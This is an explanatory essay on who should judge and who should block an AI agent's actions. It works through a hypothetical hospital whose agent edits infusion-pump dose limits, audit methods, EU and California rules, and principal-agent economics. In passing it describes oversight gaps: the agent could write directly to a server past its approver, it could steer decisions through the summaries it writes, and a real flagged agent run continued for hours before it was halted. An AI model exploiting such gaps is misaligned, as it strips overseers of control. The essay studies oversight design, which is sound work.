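# Who judges and who can block: allocating the veto in human oversight of AI

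## The two roles in oversight: judging an AI action and blocking it

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep a running AI system from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring, or watching what the system does, and intervening, or correcting or halting it. According to the paper, a person who intervenes needs both the understanding to recognize that something is wrong and enough control over the system to act on it. Some people have both, but in many organizations one person has the understanding and another has the control, and someone has to decide which of them has the final say.

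In a hypothetical hospital, infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate and check every dose a nurse enters against a drug library, a list of dose limits for each medicine. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by operating software, maintains this library. The agent proposes forty changes. All are fine except one, which multiplies the upper limit for an opioid by ten because frequent alerts from one ward made the old limit look too strict. The hospital's pharmacist would see the danger within a minute, but she cannot refuse a change to the software. Only the IT change manager can, and to him the dangerous change looks like the others, because each appears as a drug name, an old number and a new number.

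Real hospitals that have written about their drug libraries took more care. Shah and Jani (2020), in *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps*, reviewed thirteen reports and found that pharmacists worked on the library in every one, though this is less striking because their search terms included pharmacists or pharmacy. At their own London hospital, the pharmacy's medication safety team led the work for about 18 months, with advice from senior doctors, nurses and device experts. NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), a summary of guidelines from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, calls for an independent double check of every change before it goes live. The invented hospital lost these protections because the agent's proposals arrive as software changes, which routinely go to IT.

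### Judges, veto holders and the two errors

The pharmacist is a *judge*, a person or team that can tell a harmful AI action from a harmless one better than chance, with or without any authority over it. The IT change manager is the *veto holder*, the person or body whose refusal stops the action, regardless of how well they can assess it. An arrangement is *joined* when the judge also holds the veto and *separated* when someone else does.

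Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues of trouble among much that is harmless. Two rates describe how well the person does this. The *detection rate*, s, is the share of harmful actions the person flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of harmless actions the person flags. A person does better than chance, and so counts as a judge, when s is larger than f. Suppose the agent proposes 1,020 changes in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and the pharmacist flags 18 of the dangerous ones and 50 of the safe ones. Then s = 18/20 = 0.9 and f = 50/1,000 = 0.05. If the IT change manager refuses a tenth of the changes at random, both of his rates are about 0.1, so he is not a judge.

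If the hospital blocks every change the pharmacist flags, two dangerous changes still get through (*missed harms*) and fifty safe ones are stopped (*false blocks*). False blocks can also hurt patients. When the library lacks the entry a nurse needs, she has to program the pump by hand. Shah and Jani report an opioid overdose at their hospital after someone manually entered the wrong concentration. The library could not supply the right one because that hospital had not standardised the drug's concentrations.

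A *flag* is a judge's warning that an action looks harmful, but it doesn't stop the action by itself. In anomaly detection, for example, software alerts a person to odd behaviour, and the alert prevents harm only if that person can then constrain or halt the system (Manheim and Homewood, 2025, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*). A judge who lacks this power can pass the flag to someone with more authority to act on it, which is called *escalation*.

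A *veto* is the power to stop a proposal, which leaves everything as it was. That makes it a narrow form of *decision right*, the recognised right to decide on an action and have others carry it out. The IT change manager can refuse the tenfold limit, but he cannot set a sensible one instead, because that would take a right to choose a different action. If the old limit was itself dangerous, his refusal protects nobody. A right to be consulted is weaker than a veto. Bain & Company's *Decisions who does what* sets out RAPID, a scheme for assigning roles in decisions, in which people with the "input" role may give their view of a recommendation but may not veto it. A pharmacist with that role would be guaranteed a hearing but could not block the action.

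Organizations often use a single job title to cover these rights without distinguishing them. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, therefore assign authority separately for each action. One participant may propose, another may approve, and stopping, redirecting and escalating are each separate permissions. Calling the pharmacist a "reviewer" of the agent's changes does not specify which of these actions she can take.

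### The four combinations of judgement and authority

A person overseeing an AI may have the judgement to recognise a wrong action, the authority to block it, both, or neither. A radiologist who reads brain scans with an AI tool usually has both. She can see when the tool has marked a bleed where there is none, and she can overrule it in her report on that patient.

The pharmacist can judge but has no authority to block. Zheng and colleagues note that the "critic" in some research systems built from several AI agents may also identify a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

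An IT change manager has the authority to block a change but not the knowledge to judge it, and this arrangement is common in software. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote them. DORA, a research programme on how organizations deliver software, notes in *Streamlining change approval* that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications. In its 2019 data, DORA found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes, but did find an association with slower delivery. These are correlations across companies from a time when people wrote the changes, so they are weak evidence of how a board would cope with an AI agent. They are still a reason not to assume that any approval step makes things safer.

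In the remaining combination, a person can neither judge an AI action nor block it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a manager whom the organization names as responsible for an AI system that he neither understands nor can change. This is easy to overlook because the organization chart shows that someone is in charge. Gaube and colleagues regard the illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, as the most serious way for oversight to fail.

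Written rules don't always show who controls a decision, so economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide under rules or contracts, from *real authority*, effective control over what the organization decides. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) presents a mathematical model of how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. She then *rubber-stamps*, meaning that she approves proposals without an assessment that could have led to refusal. In the hospital, the IT change manager has formal authority. If he phones the pharmacist and always does as she advises, she has real authority. If he approves whatever arrives, the AI agent has it. Rubber-stamping can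 be reasonable in Aghion and Tirole's model because the two parties' aims overlap, but nobody at the hospital has checked whether that holds for the agent. The agent may also write the summary that the IT change manager reads, and as Zheng and colleagues point out, whoever selects the evidence can shape a decision without any right of final approval.

### Three levels of decision

The same split between judging and blocking occurs at three levels, which differ in how much time people have, whether they can undo a mistake, and how many decisions they face.

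| Level | Time to decide | Can people undo it? | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action by an agent | Seconds to hours | Sometimes: a setting yes, a sent email or a delivered dose no | Millions a week at a large AI company |
| One case about a user | Hours to days | In part: a company can lift a ban, but it can hardly take back a report to the police | Far fewer, since automatic filters pick the cases that staff see |
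| Release of a model | Weeks to months | A company can withdraw a model it runs itself, but not one that others have downloaded | Few enough to discuss each one |

The hospital's problem concerns single actions by an agent, but agents at AI companies take far too many actions for people to approve one by one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about agents that work inside them. On the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatic monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, which comes to roughly 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, or about one in 2,000.

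Asking users to approve more of these actions may not help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who work with agents, recommends that tools take into account that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead favours human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

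Reversibility matters because a late veto may be useless. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, payments, changes to live databases and code deployment as actions for which later review may not be enough. The hospital can restore an old dose limit in seconds, but once a pump has given a patient a dose under the new one, neither restoring the limit nor switching off the agent can undo that dose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same doubt about emergency kill switches and rollbacks in general.

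Judging can also be much faster than blocking. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. It is unclear from these times alone whether the reviewer lacked the power to stop the run or needed the time to be sure.

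Cases about users move more slowly and involve more people. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It is unclear who decided against a report. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says management did, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) says the employees did. Both articles draw on the Wall Street Journal. If management overrode the people who had studied the case, the roles of judging and deciding were separated, and if those people made the decision themselves, the roles were closer to joined. In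 either version, the ban had already blocked the account, and reporting the user to the police was a further action that someone needed the right to start, which a veto alone would not have given them.

Decisions to release a model are rare and slow by comparison, and they happen at senior levels of the company. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make them, including chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety policy. There is time for tests and argument, but a mistake reaches every user of the model at once.

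### Why the roles drift apart

Nobody at the hospital decided that the person who understands doses should be unable to stop a wrong one. Such splits tend to arise without a plan. One cause, older than AI, is that expertise is found lower in an organization than authority. People learn what a dose does by working with doses, and much of what they learn is *specific knowledge*, which is hard to pass on in a form the recipient can act on. The pharmacist can tell the IT change manager that one limit is too high, but she cannot pass on her ability to spot the next one. Managers, meanwhile, take on more matters than they can study, and in Aghion and Tirole's account an overloaded boss ends up endorsing many poor projects without wishing to.

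Liability has the same effect, because it attaches to an office. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, notes that current governance rules make a named person or organization responsible for an AI system's risks. (Some laws also put duties on the overseers themselves.) A hospital that has to name someone will tend to name the holder of a senior post and then want that post to have the veto, since few people accept blame for something they could not have stopped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly concludes that the accountable person also needs information, competence and time, but it offers this as a design argument, and a job title does not provide any of the three.

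Rules on the segregation of duties require someone other than the author to approve a change, but they need not take approval away from the people who know the work. As DORA points out, a colleague from the same team can satisfy such a rule, and a second pharmacist could do so at the hospital. The separation between knowing and approving comes from sending the approval to someone higher up or outside the team.

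An AI agent with access to the hospital's systems could change dose limits, a staff rota and the billing codes for surgery in one afternoon, and no single approver knows all of these fields. It may matter even more that the agent, rather than a human expert, writes the proposal. When a pharmacist entered a new dose limit, the pharmacist had already judged it, so the IT change manager could approve it unread at little risk. When an agent writes the proposal, the change can reach the pump without being reviewed by anyone who understands it.

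## Finding out who can judge and who can block

An organization can look for this gap with a five-step audit. It first lists the points at which someone could stop an AI action, then records who sees the proposal at each point and who can stop it. The next two steps, which take most of the effort, test how well those people judge and whether their refusals stop the action. Finally, the organization compares the results.

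In the invented hospital, a change to the drug library passes through four points. The agent writes it, the IT change manager approves it, a server sends the new library to the pumps, and a nurse programs a dose that the pump checks against the new limit. The manager can refuse a change, while the pharmacist only receives a list of changes. The nurse can decline to start an infusion, but the tenfold limit has removed the pump alert that would normally make her hesitate. The hospital should also look for ways around these points. If the agent has a password that lets it write directly to the server, the manager cannot block changes made that way.

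Some decision points are slower and easier to overlook. Besides real-time oversight of single outputs, Gaube and colleagues describe systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, watch results over time and retrain the system, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce laws and contracts. A hospital committee that can rewrite the agent's instructions therefore belongs on the list, even if it never sees individual changes. The paper treats overseers as roles, not individuals, so one person may appear at several points. Its template for documenting oversight has separate entries for an overseer's abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that responsibility could end up with neither of two formally designated overseers.

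It also helps to ask overseers what they think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the four needs they named afterwards was a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. These were small workshops about grading, so they provide little evidence of how common such confusion is. Interviews and templates record what people believe their powers are, so the audit then tests those powers.

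### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what to test for. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it. So does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default.
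- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the task.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A manager whose bonus depends on approving changes quickly may not meet this condition.

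The paper leaves competence off the list because it takes competence to mean knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions largely cover. All four conditions are matters of degree, and the paper does not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting.

The pharmacist has epistemic access but no causal power, and the IT change manager has the reverse, so by this definition neither is an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they meet the first three conditions. Neither would then be responsible for stopping the tenfold limit, although the hospital would probably blame the manager.

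The definition does not let the two of them meet the conditions together, because each person who shares responsibility must have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The paper leaves out group responsibility for simplicity and says that the definition could be adapted to include it. There is a good case for doing so. The manager can refuse the tenfold limit without understanding opioids. He has to know that this change is dangerous, which he can learn from a flag raised by a pharmacist he trusts, and that his refusal will stop it.

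The team then works only if the flag reaches the manager before he approves the change, and he believes it and acts. Gaube and colleagues count coordination as part of the capability to intervene when several people share the work. Intentions are harder to pool than knowledge, because a careful pharmacist cannot make up for a manager who ignores her. If she flags 80% of dangerous changes and he acts in time on 90% of her flags, the team stops only 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9), assuming that he catches none on his own and is equally likely to act on each of her correct flags. An audit should therefore test the team as well as its members, by planting a dangerous change and checking whether it would have reached a pump.

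### Testing judgement with planted cases

To measure how well people judge, the hospital can plant proposals that it already knows to be harmful or harmless. Suppose two senior pharmacists who will not take the test write 200 changes in the agent's usual format, 40 of them harmful and 160 harmless. They base some of the harmful ones on past incidents and make others by altering the agent's real proposals. The pharmacist and the manager each review all 200 separately, with the same screen and the same amount of time they would have at work. Ideally, the planted changes arrive among real ones over several months. Staff know that the hospital runs such tests but not which changes are planted, and a technical lock stops planted changes from reaching the pumps.

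| | Pharmacist | IT change manager |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged, out of 40 | 32 | 12 |
| Detection rate s (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.90) | 0.30 (0.18 to 0.45) |
| Harmless changes flagged, out of 160 | 8 | 4 |
| False-alarm rate f (95% interval) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.025 (0.01 to 0.06) |

The intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, show how far chance could have moved the results. The pharmacist's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.90. If the agent proposes 20 dangerous changes in a year, she might miss two or seven. Four times as many harmful cases would roughly halve the interval. The test is still large enough to show that she detects more than the manager, because the low end of her interval is well above the high end of his. The test cannot show which of them raises fewer false alarms.

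The manager counts as a judge, though a weak one, because he does better than chance. Of the 16 changes he flagged, 12 were harmful, whereas about three would have been if he had picked 16 of the 200 at random. The hospital should look at which 12 harmful changes he caught. If the pharmacist caught them all too, his review adds no detections to hers. If they include the eight she missed, the two of them together caught all 40.

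A low score can also have several causes. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The hospital could repeat the test with a screen that shows the usual dose range for each drug. If the manager's detection rate rises, the screen was part of the problem. Another possible cause, discussed by Sterz and colleagues, is that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it. The hospital could check for this by having half the testers write down a safe limit before they see the agent's number.

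A test of this size cannot show how reliably the pharmacist catches kinds of harmful change that appear in only a few cases. For example, five of the 40 harmful changes might concern doses for newborns, and the pharmacist might catch all five. Someone who catches only 55% of such changes would still catch all five about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence that the pharmacist can judge newborn doses. The test also includes only errors that the case writers thought of, and the agent may make others.

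Harmful changes are also more common in the test than at work. They make up a fifth of the planted changes but only about 2% of the real ones (20 of 1,020 in a year). At the rates in the table, the pharmacist would flag 16 harmful changes and 50 safe ones over the year, so only about one in four of her flags would be right, compared with four in five in the test. Her detection rate may also be lower at work. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and Sterz and colleagues describe the "learned carelessness" that can set in when a reliable system causes no trouble for a while. The interval doesn't account for any of these differences, because it allows only for chance.

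### Testing authority with a live refusal

A good score does not show whether the person can stop a change. The hospital needs a refusal exercise to test that. The hospital picks a real change that can safely wait and asks the veto holder to refuse it, without warning the staff who would have to carry out the refusal. An observer records when the veto holder refused and when the change could no longer reach a patient, then checks an actual pump to see whether the old limit is still there. The hospital should repeat the exercise at night, with the manager's deputy, and with a change that the server has already begun to send out.

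How quickly an action stops matters as much as whether it stops. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person who has only a split second to override may have no real causal power. Before the OpenAI incident described earlier, a drill could have shown how much of the delay between review and shutdown was time the company needed to halt a run.

Logs are a poor substitute for the exercise. A practitioner commenting on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a European Commission forum discussion, argues that most current tools can show that someone recorded an override but not that the action could still be reversed at that point. This is one person's opinion, but the distinction is sound. For example, the hospital's log might show a refusal at 10:05 for a change that reached the pumps at 10:00.

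The auditor can also use the record of past refusals to check whether refusals last. For each one, the auditor finds out whether the change stayed out, whether the agent or a colleague submitted it again under another name, and whether a different approver let it through. The auditor also asks what happened to the person who refused. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output pass because they fear they could not explain themselves. The manager may seldom use his formal veto if approving takes one click and refusing takes a form and a meeting.

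The auditor should then list everyone who can reverse a refusal. A way to reverse refusals is useful because some of them are false blocks. But if any head of ward can get a change through by phoning the IT director, the manager's veto only delays the change. The auditor should also record whether whoever reverses a refusal must give reasons, and whether the person who refused is told.

The pharmacist should take part in the exercise too, although she has no veto. If she phones the manager about a planted change and he stops it within ten minutes, she has some authority that the rules do not mention. The hospital should repeat the exercise when he is on leave, because her authority may depend on her working relationship with him.

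The override rate in the log, the share of proposals that the overseer refuses, can't replace these tests, because a low rate proves nothing by itself. With 20 dangerous changes among 1,020, a perfect overseer would refuse 20, or 2%. The manager, at his tested rates, would refuse about 31, or 3%, of which six would be dangerous. Someone who refused 3% of the changes at random would have the same override rate as the manager but would stop, on average, fewer than one dangerous change a year. A low rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, that the consequences of refusing deter the overseer, or that the overseer is rubber-stamping proposals (a later section gives the evidence for this).

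To tell these apart, the hospital has to examine what the overseer approved. It could ask experts to recheck a sample, but this is slow when dangerous changes are rare. The manager would approve about 989 changes a year, including 14 dangerous ones, so a sample of 100 would contain one or two of those. The hospital could get an answer sooner by using planted cases.

### Comparing the results

The last step is to compare the two sets of results for each decision point. At the hospital, the person who detects 80% of the harmful changes cannot refuse them, and the person who can refuse them detects 30%. The arrangement is separated, with a gap of 50 percentage points. The hospital should make this comparison for each kind of change, because the result can differ. If the agent proposes new network settings for the pumps, the manager may well be the better judge, in which case the arrangement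 is joined for those changes.

The comparison may also show that nobody at a decision point scores well on either test. Moving the veto among the people there would not help, so the hospital would have to bring in someone who can judge the change, or stop the agent from making it.

### What the law requires

The law partly determines whether an organization may leave the two roles separate. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their conditions of epistemic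 access, causal power and self-control, but find little direct equivalent for their condition of fitting intentions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support. This most naturally means that each overseer needs all three, but the wording does not settle the point. A hospital could argue that a pharmacist and a manager who work closely together satisfy the requirement, because the provision refers to persons in the plural, what is "necessary" depends on the task, and the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources for oversight. The deployer, as an organization, must suspend a system that may present a risk, so someone there needs the power to do it, though not necessarily the overseer.

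Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, so one probably can't supply the competence and the other the authority. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

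None of these duties applied in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the hospital's agent counts as a safety component of the infusion pumps, the later date would probably apply. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which may clarify who needs what. The technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested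 standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it deals with quality management.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions about individuals based solely on automated processing. In guidelines from the same year, the EU's data protection authorities explained that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule. They said the reviewer should have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This describes a single person more clearly than the AI Act does, although the guidelines only interpret the law and are not binding.

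California most tightly links the ability to judge with the power to block. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, define when a business has let technology replace human decision-making. To avoid that label, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision "based on their analysis". Because the analysis must be the reviewer's own, a manager who signs off on a colleague's view would not seem to qualify. This test determines which businesses the rules cover, and does not oblige every business to appoint such a reviewer. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* quotes a similar requirement for the person who reviews an appeal against an automated decision. The definitions took effect on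 1 January 2026, but according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use the technology for significant decisions do not have to comply until 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Competence and authority in the same person? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26: choice of overseers | Probably, but the wording leaves room for a team | No: December 2027 or August 2028 |
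| AI Act, Article 14: two people verify a biometric match | Yes, in each of the two | No: December 2027 |
| EU data protection guidelines | Yes | Yes, as guidance on a law in force |
| California: human involvement | Yes, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | Definition yes, duties from January 2027 |

None of the provisions in the table requires an organization to measure whether its overseers can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, which is a weaker requirement than catching 80% of dangerous cases. California's rules and the data protection rules also concern decisions about individuals, so they would not normally apply to a change to a drug library. The hospital's audit would therefore be voluntary for now.

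In practice, California's test may even separate the power to block a decision from the ability to judge it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect reviews to go to relatively "high-up" staff because reviewers need explicit authority. A business could instead give the veto to staff who already understand the cases, but it may find it easier to use senior staff who already have it. These senior staff would still have to analyse each case themselves to meet the definition, and they may have neither the time nor the specific knowledge to do it well.

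## Choosing between advice, a veto and full delegation

The audit may show that the pharmacist can judge the AI agent's changes and the IT change manager can block them. The hospital could then have her advise him and leave the decision to him, let her decide but keep a right for him to refuse, or let her decide alone. Economists have compared these arrangements for decades, usually with a boss and a better-informed subordinate in mind. They call the boss the *principal* and the subordinate the *agent*. In oversight, the veto holder corresponds to the principal and the human reviewer to the agent. (The AI agent whose work they check is a different party.)

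### Moving the knowledge or the decision right

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from how hard it is to pass knowledge on. Decisions improve when the person who makes them has the relevant knowledge. An organization can achieve this by passing the knowledge to the person with the decision right, or by giving the decision right to the person who already has the knowledge. The hospital could teach the manager about doses, or it could give the pharmacist the veto.

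Teaching the manager what the pharmacist knows about doses takes a lot of work, because much of it is specific knowledge. Jensen and Meckling explain why this looks easier in hindsight. After an accident, anyone can name the one fact that would have prevented it, and that fact would have been easy to pass on. Beforehand, nobody knows which fact will matter, so the expert has to pass on much more, most of which the recipient will never use. One sentence about opioids would have been enough for the manager to stop the tenfold limit, but the pharmacist had no way of knowing which sentence he would need.

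Moving a decision right also has a cost, because the person who receives it may use it for their own ends. Jensen and Meckling call the resulting costs *agency costs*, which include the cost of incentives and checks and the losses that these fail to prevent. As a right moves down the hierarchy towards the people with the knowledge, losses from poor information fall and losses from conflicting aims rise. The right belongs at the level where the sum of the two is smallest. Suppose uninformed decisions about dose limits would cost the hospital 100 a year if the chief executive approved the limits, 60 if the IT change manager did, 15 if the chief pharmacist did and 10 if a ward pharmacist did. Conflicting aims would cost 0, 5, 15 and 35 respectively, giving totals of 100, 65, 30 and 45. The chief pharmacist should therefore decide, although some losses of both kinds would remain.

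New technology can shift this balance in either direction. In Jensen and Meckling's examples, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed sales data to direct its shops almost hour by hour, while central buyers at the retailer J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to store managers, who then chose their own stock. A screen that explains dose ranges to the IT change manager would be a reason to leave the veto with him, while one that explains the pump software to the pharmacist would be a reason to move it to her.

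In a market, people who can make better use of a right tend to buy it. A pharmacist cannot buy the veto from the IT department, so when an organization assigns the veto badly, management has to correct the assignment deliberately.

### Keeping the proposer away from the approval

Giving the veto to the person who knows most can look like letting people mark their own work. The standard argument against that comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, who divide a decision into four steps:

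- **Initiation:** someone proposes what to do.
- **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation:** someone carries them out.
- **Monitoring:** someone measures how well the people involved performed and rewards them accordingly.

In a large company, shareholders bear most of the loss when a decision goes wrong, so the managers who propose and carry out decisions may favour projects that suit themselves. Fama and Jensen expect such organizations to survive only if they separate ratifying and monitoring a decision from proposing and carrying it out, so that no single person has exclusive control of both.

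At the hospital, the AI agent initiates and implements the changes. It bears none of the loss if a patient gets the wrong dose, so the case for an independent approver is strong. But the pharmacist and the IT change manager are equally independent of the agent. Fama and Jensen's rule requires separating the approver from the proposer, but not from the judge. Their reasoning favours joining judge and approver. They expect complex organizations to spread ratification and monitoring among the people who have the relevant knowledge, and they attribute internal managers' influence on company boards to the specific information those managers bring.

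The pharmacist would lose her independence if she wrote the agent's instructions or earned a bonus for each change it completed. In that case, a second pharmacist could approve the changes, as under segregation-of-duties rules.

Fama and Jensen allow an exception for small firms where one or two people have nearly all the relevant knowledge. Those people can efficiently propose and approve the same decisions if they also own the firm, because they then bear the losses from their mistakes. Small law and accounting partnerships work this way. The exception does not cover a hospital that wants to let its AI agent approve its own changes, because patients bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

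Fama and Jensen based this theory on observing which kinds of organization last, including corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits. Their argument is a good reason not to let a proposer approve its own work. But they did not measure how many bad decisions a separate approver prevents, so they give no estimate of how much a hospital would gain from any particular approver.

### How authority affects the reviewer's effort

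A reviewer has to find out whether a change is harmful, and she may try harder if her view will prevail. In their 1997 model, Aghion and Tirole weigh this extra effort against the veto holder's loss of control. Several possible actions look identical at first. One is best for the veto holder, and one, perhaps the same, is best for the reviewer. At least one is so bad that nobody would choose blindly, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. The model uses these quantities:

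- **B** is what the veto holder gains from his favourite action, and **b** is what the reviewer gains from hers.
- **α** is the share of B that the veto holder gets, on average, when the reviewer's favourite goes ahead.
- **β** is the share of b that the reviewer gets, on average, when the veto holder's favourite goes ahead. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that the two want more similar things.
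- **E** is the chance that the veto holder learns what every action is worth.
- **e** is the chance that the reviewer learns this, and **g(e)** is what the effort costs her.

In the original model, both people choose how hard to work. Holding E fixed simplifies the comparison, because the veto holder's disutility of effort is then the same either way and cancels.

If the veto holder keeps authority, he takes his favourite action whenever he is informed. If only the reviewer is informed, he approves her proposal, because αB is better than nothing. His expected payoff is

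EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If he delegates, she takes her favourite action whenever she is informed, and adopts his suggestion if only he is. His payoff becomes

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

When he has authority, her payoff is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e). Learning something helps her only when he has learned nothing, so she works until the marginal disutility of effort, g′(e), equals (1 − E)b. When she has authority, her payoff is eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e), and she works until g′(e) equals (1 − Eβ)b. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has authority as when he does.

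Take g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and let B = b = 1, E = 0.6 and β = 0.5.

| | Veto holder keeps authority | Reviewer has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's effort, e | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Veto holder's payoff if α = 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Veto holder's payoff if α = 0.7 | 0.712 | 0.670 |

Delegation adds 0.3 to the probability that the reviewer is informed. The veto holder benefits only in the 40% of cases in which he is uninformed, so his expected gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × α. He loses a share 1 − α of his payoff whenever both are informed and the reviewer gets her way, so his expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6 × (1 − α). At α = 0.8 the gain is 0.096 and the loss is 0.084. At α = 0.7 the gain is 0.084 and the loss is 0.126. The two are equal when α is about 0.78.

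In this model, delegation would not benefit the veto holder if the reviewer worked equally hard with or without the veto. A hospital that cites the model as a reason to give its pharmacist the veto should therefore ask whether having it would make her check more carefully. A conscientious pharmacist might check just as carefully if she could only advise.

Whether the veto holder delegates matters less when he can seldom judge for himself. With E = 0.1, the reviewer's effort is 0.9 when he holds authority and 0.95 when she does, and at α = 0.7 delegation is only slightly better, at 0.670 against 0.667. He approves nearly everything she proposes anyway, so giving up his formal authority changes little.

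Authority also affects what the reviewer tells him beforehand. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping the boss become informed only if β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.5 and the reviewer's effort e under his authority is 0.4, so she would help him. If β were 0.3, she would keep quiet, because he would use the information to overrule her too often.

Delegation can even reduce a reviewer's effort. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add an option that the agent already knows is good for her and bad for the principal. With full authority, she can take it without investigating. If this option is worth 0.7 to her in the example, her effort falls to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, below the 0.4 she would put in as a subordinate. Refusing every change unread could be such an option for a pharmacist whom the hospital blames for accidents but not delays. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is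 to rule the option out beforehand or let the principal veto it.

A principal can also choose an arrangement between keeping authority and giving it up. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse the action later. Reversal causes some loss, so he does it only when leaving the action in place would cause a larger one. This suits actions that people can undo, such as setting a new dose limit for a drug that no ward is using yet.

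### Sharing the decision with an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this model to a person and an AI that work on the same decision. The AI replaces the principal's own investigation. With chance E it learns what every option is worth, at no extra cost, and then picks the principal's favourite. The organization chooses whether the AI or the person has the final say. The payoffs have the same form as before, so the earlier numbers still apply. The person should decide if α = 0.8, and the AI if α = 0.7.

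A person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to look closely and may "fall asleep at the wheel", in the paper's words. People also put in less effort as the AI gets better, regardless of who has the final say. The results below use the paper's payoffs, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| AI's chance of knowing, E | Person's effort if the AI decides | Payoff if the AI decides | Person's effort if the person decides | Payoff if the person decides |
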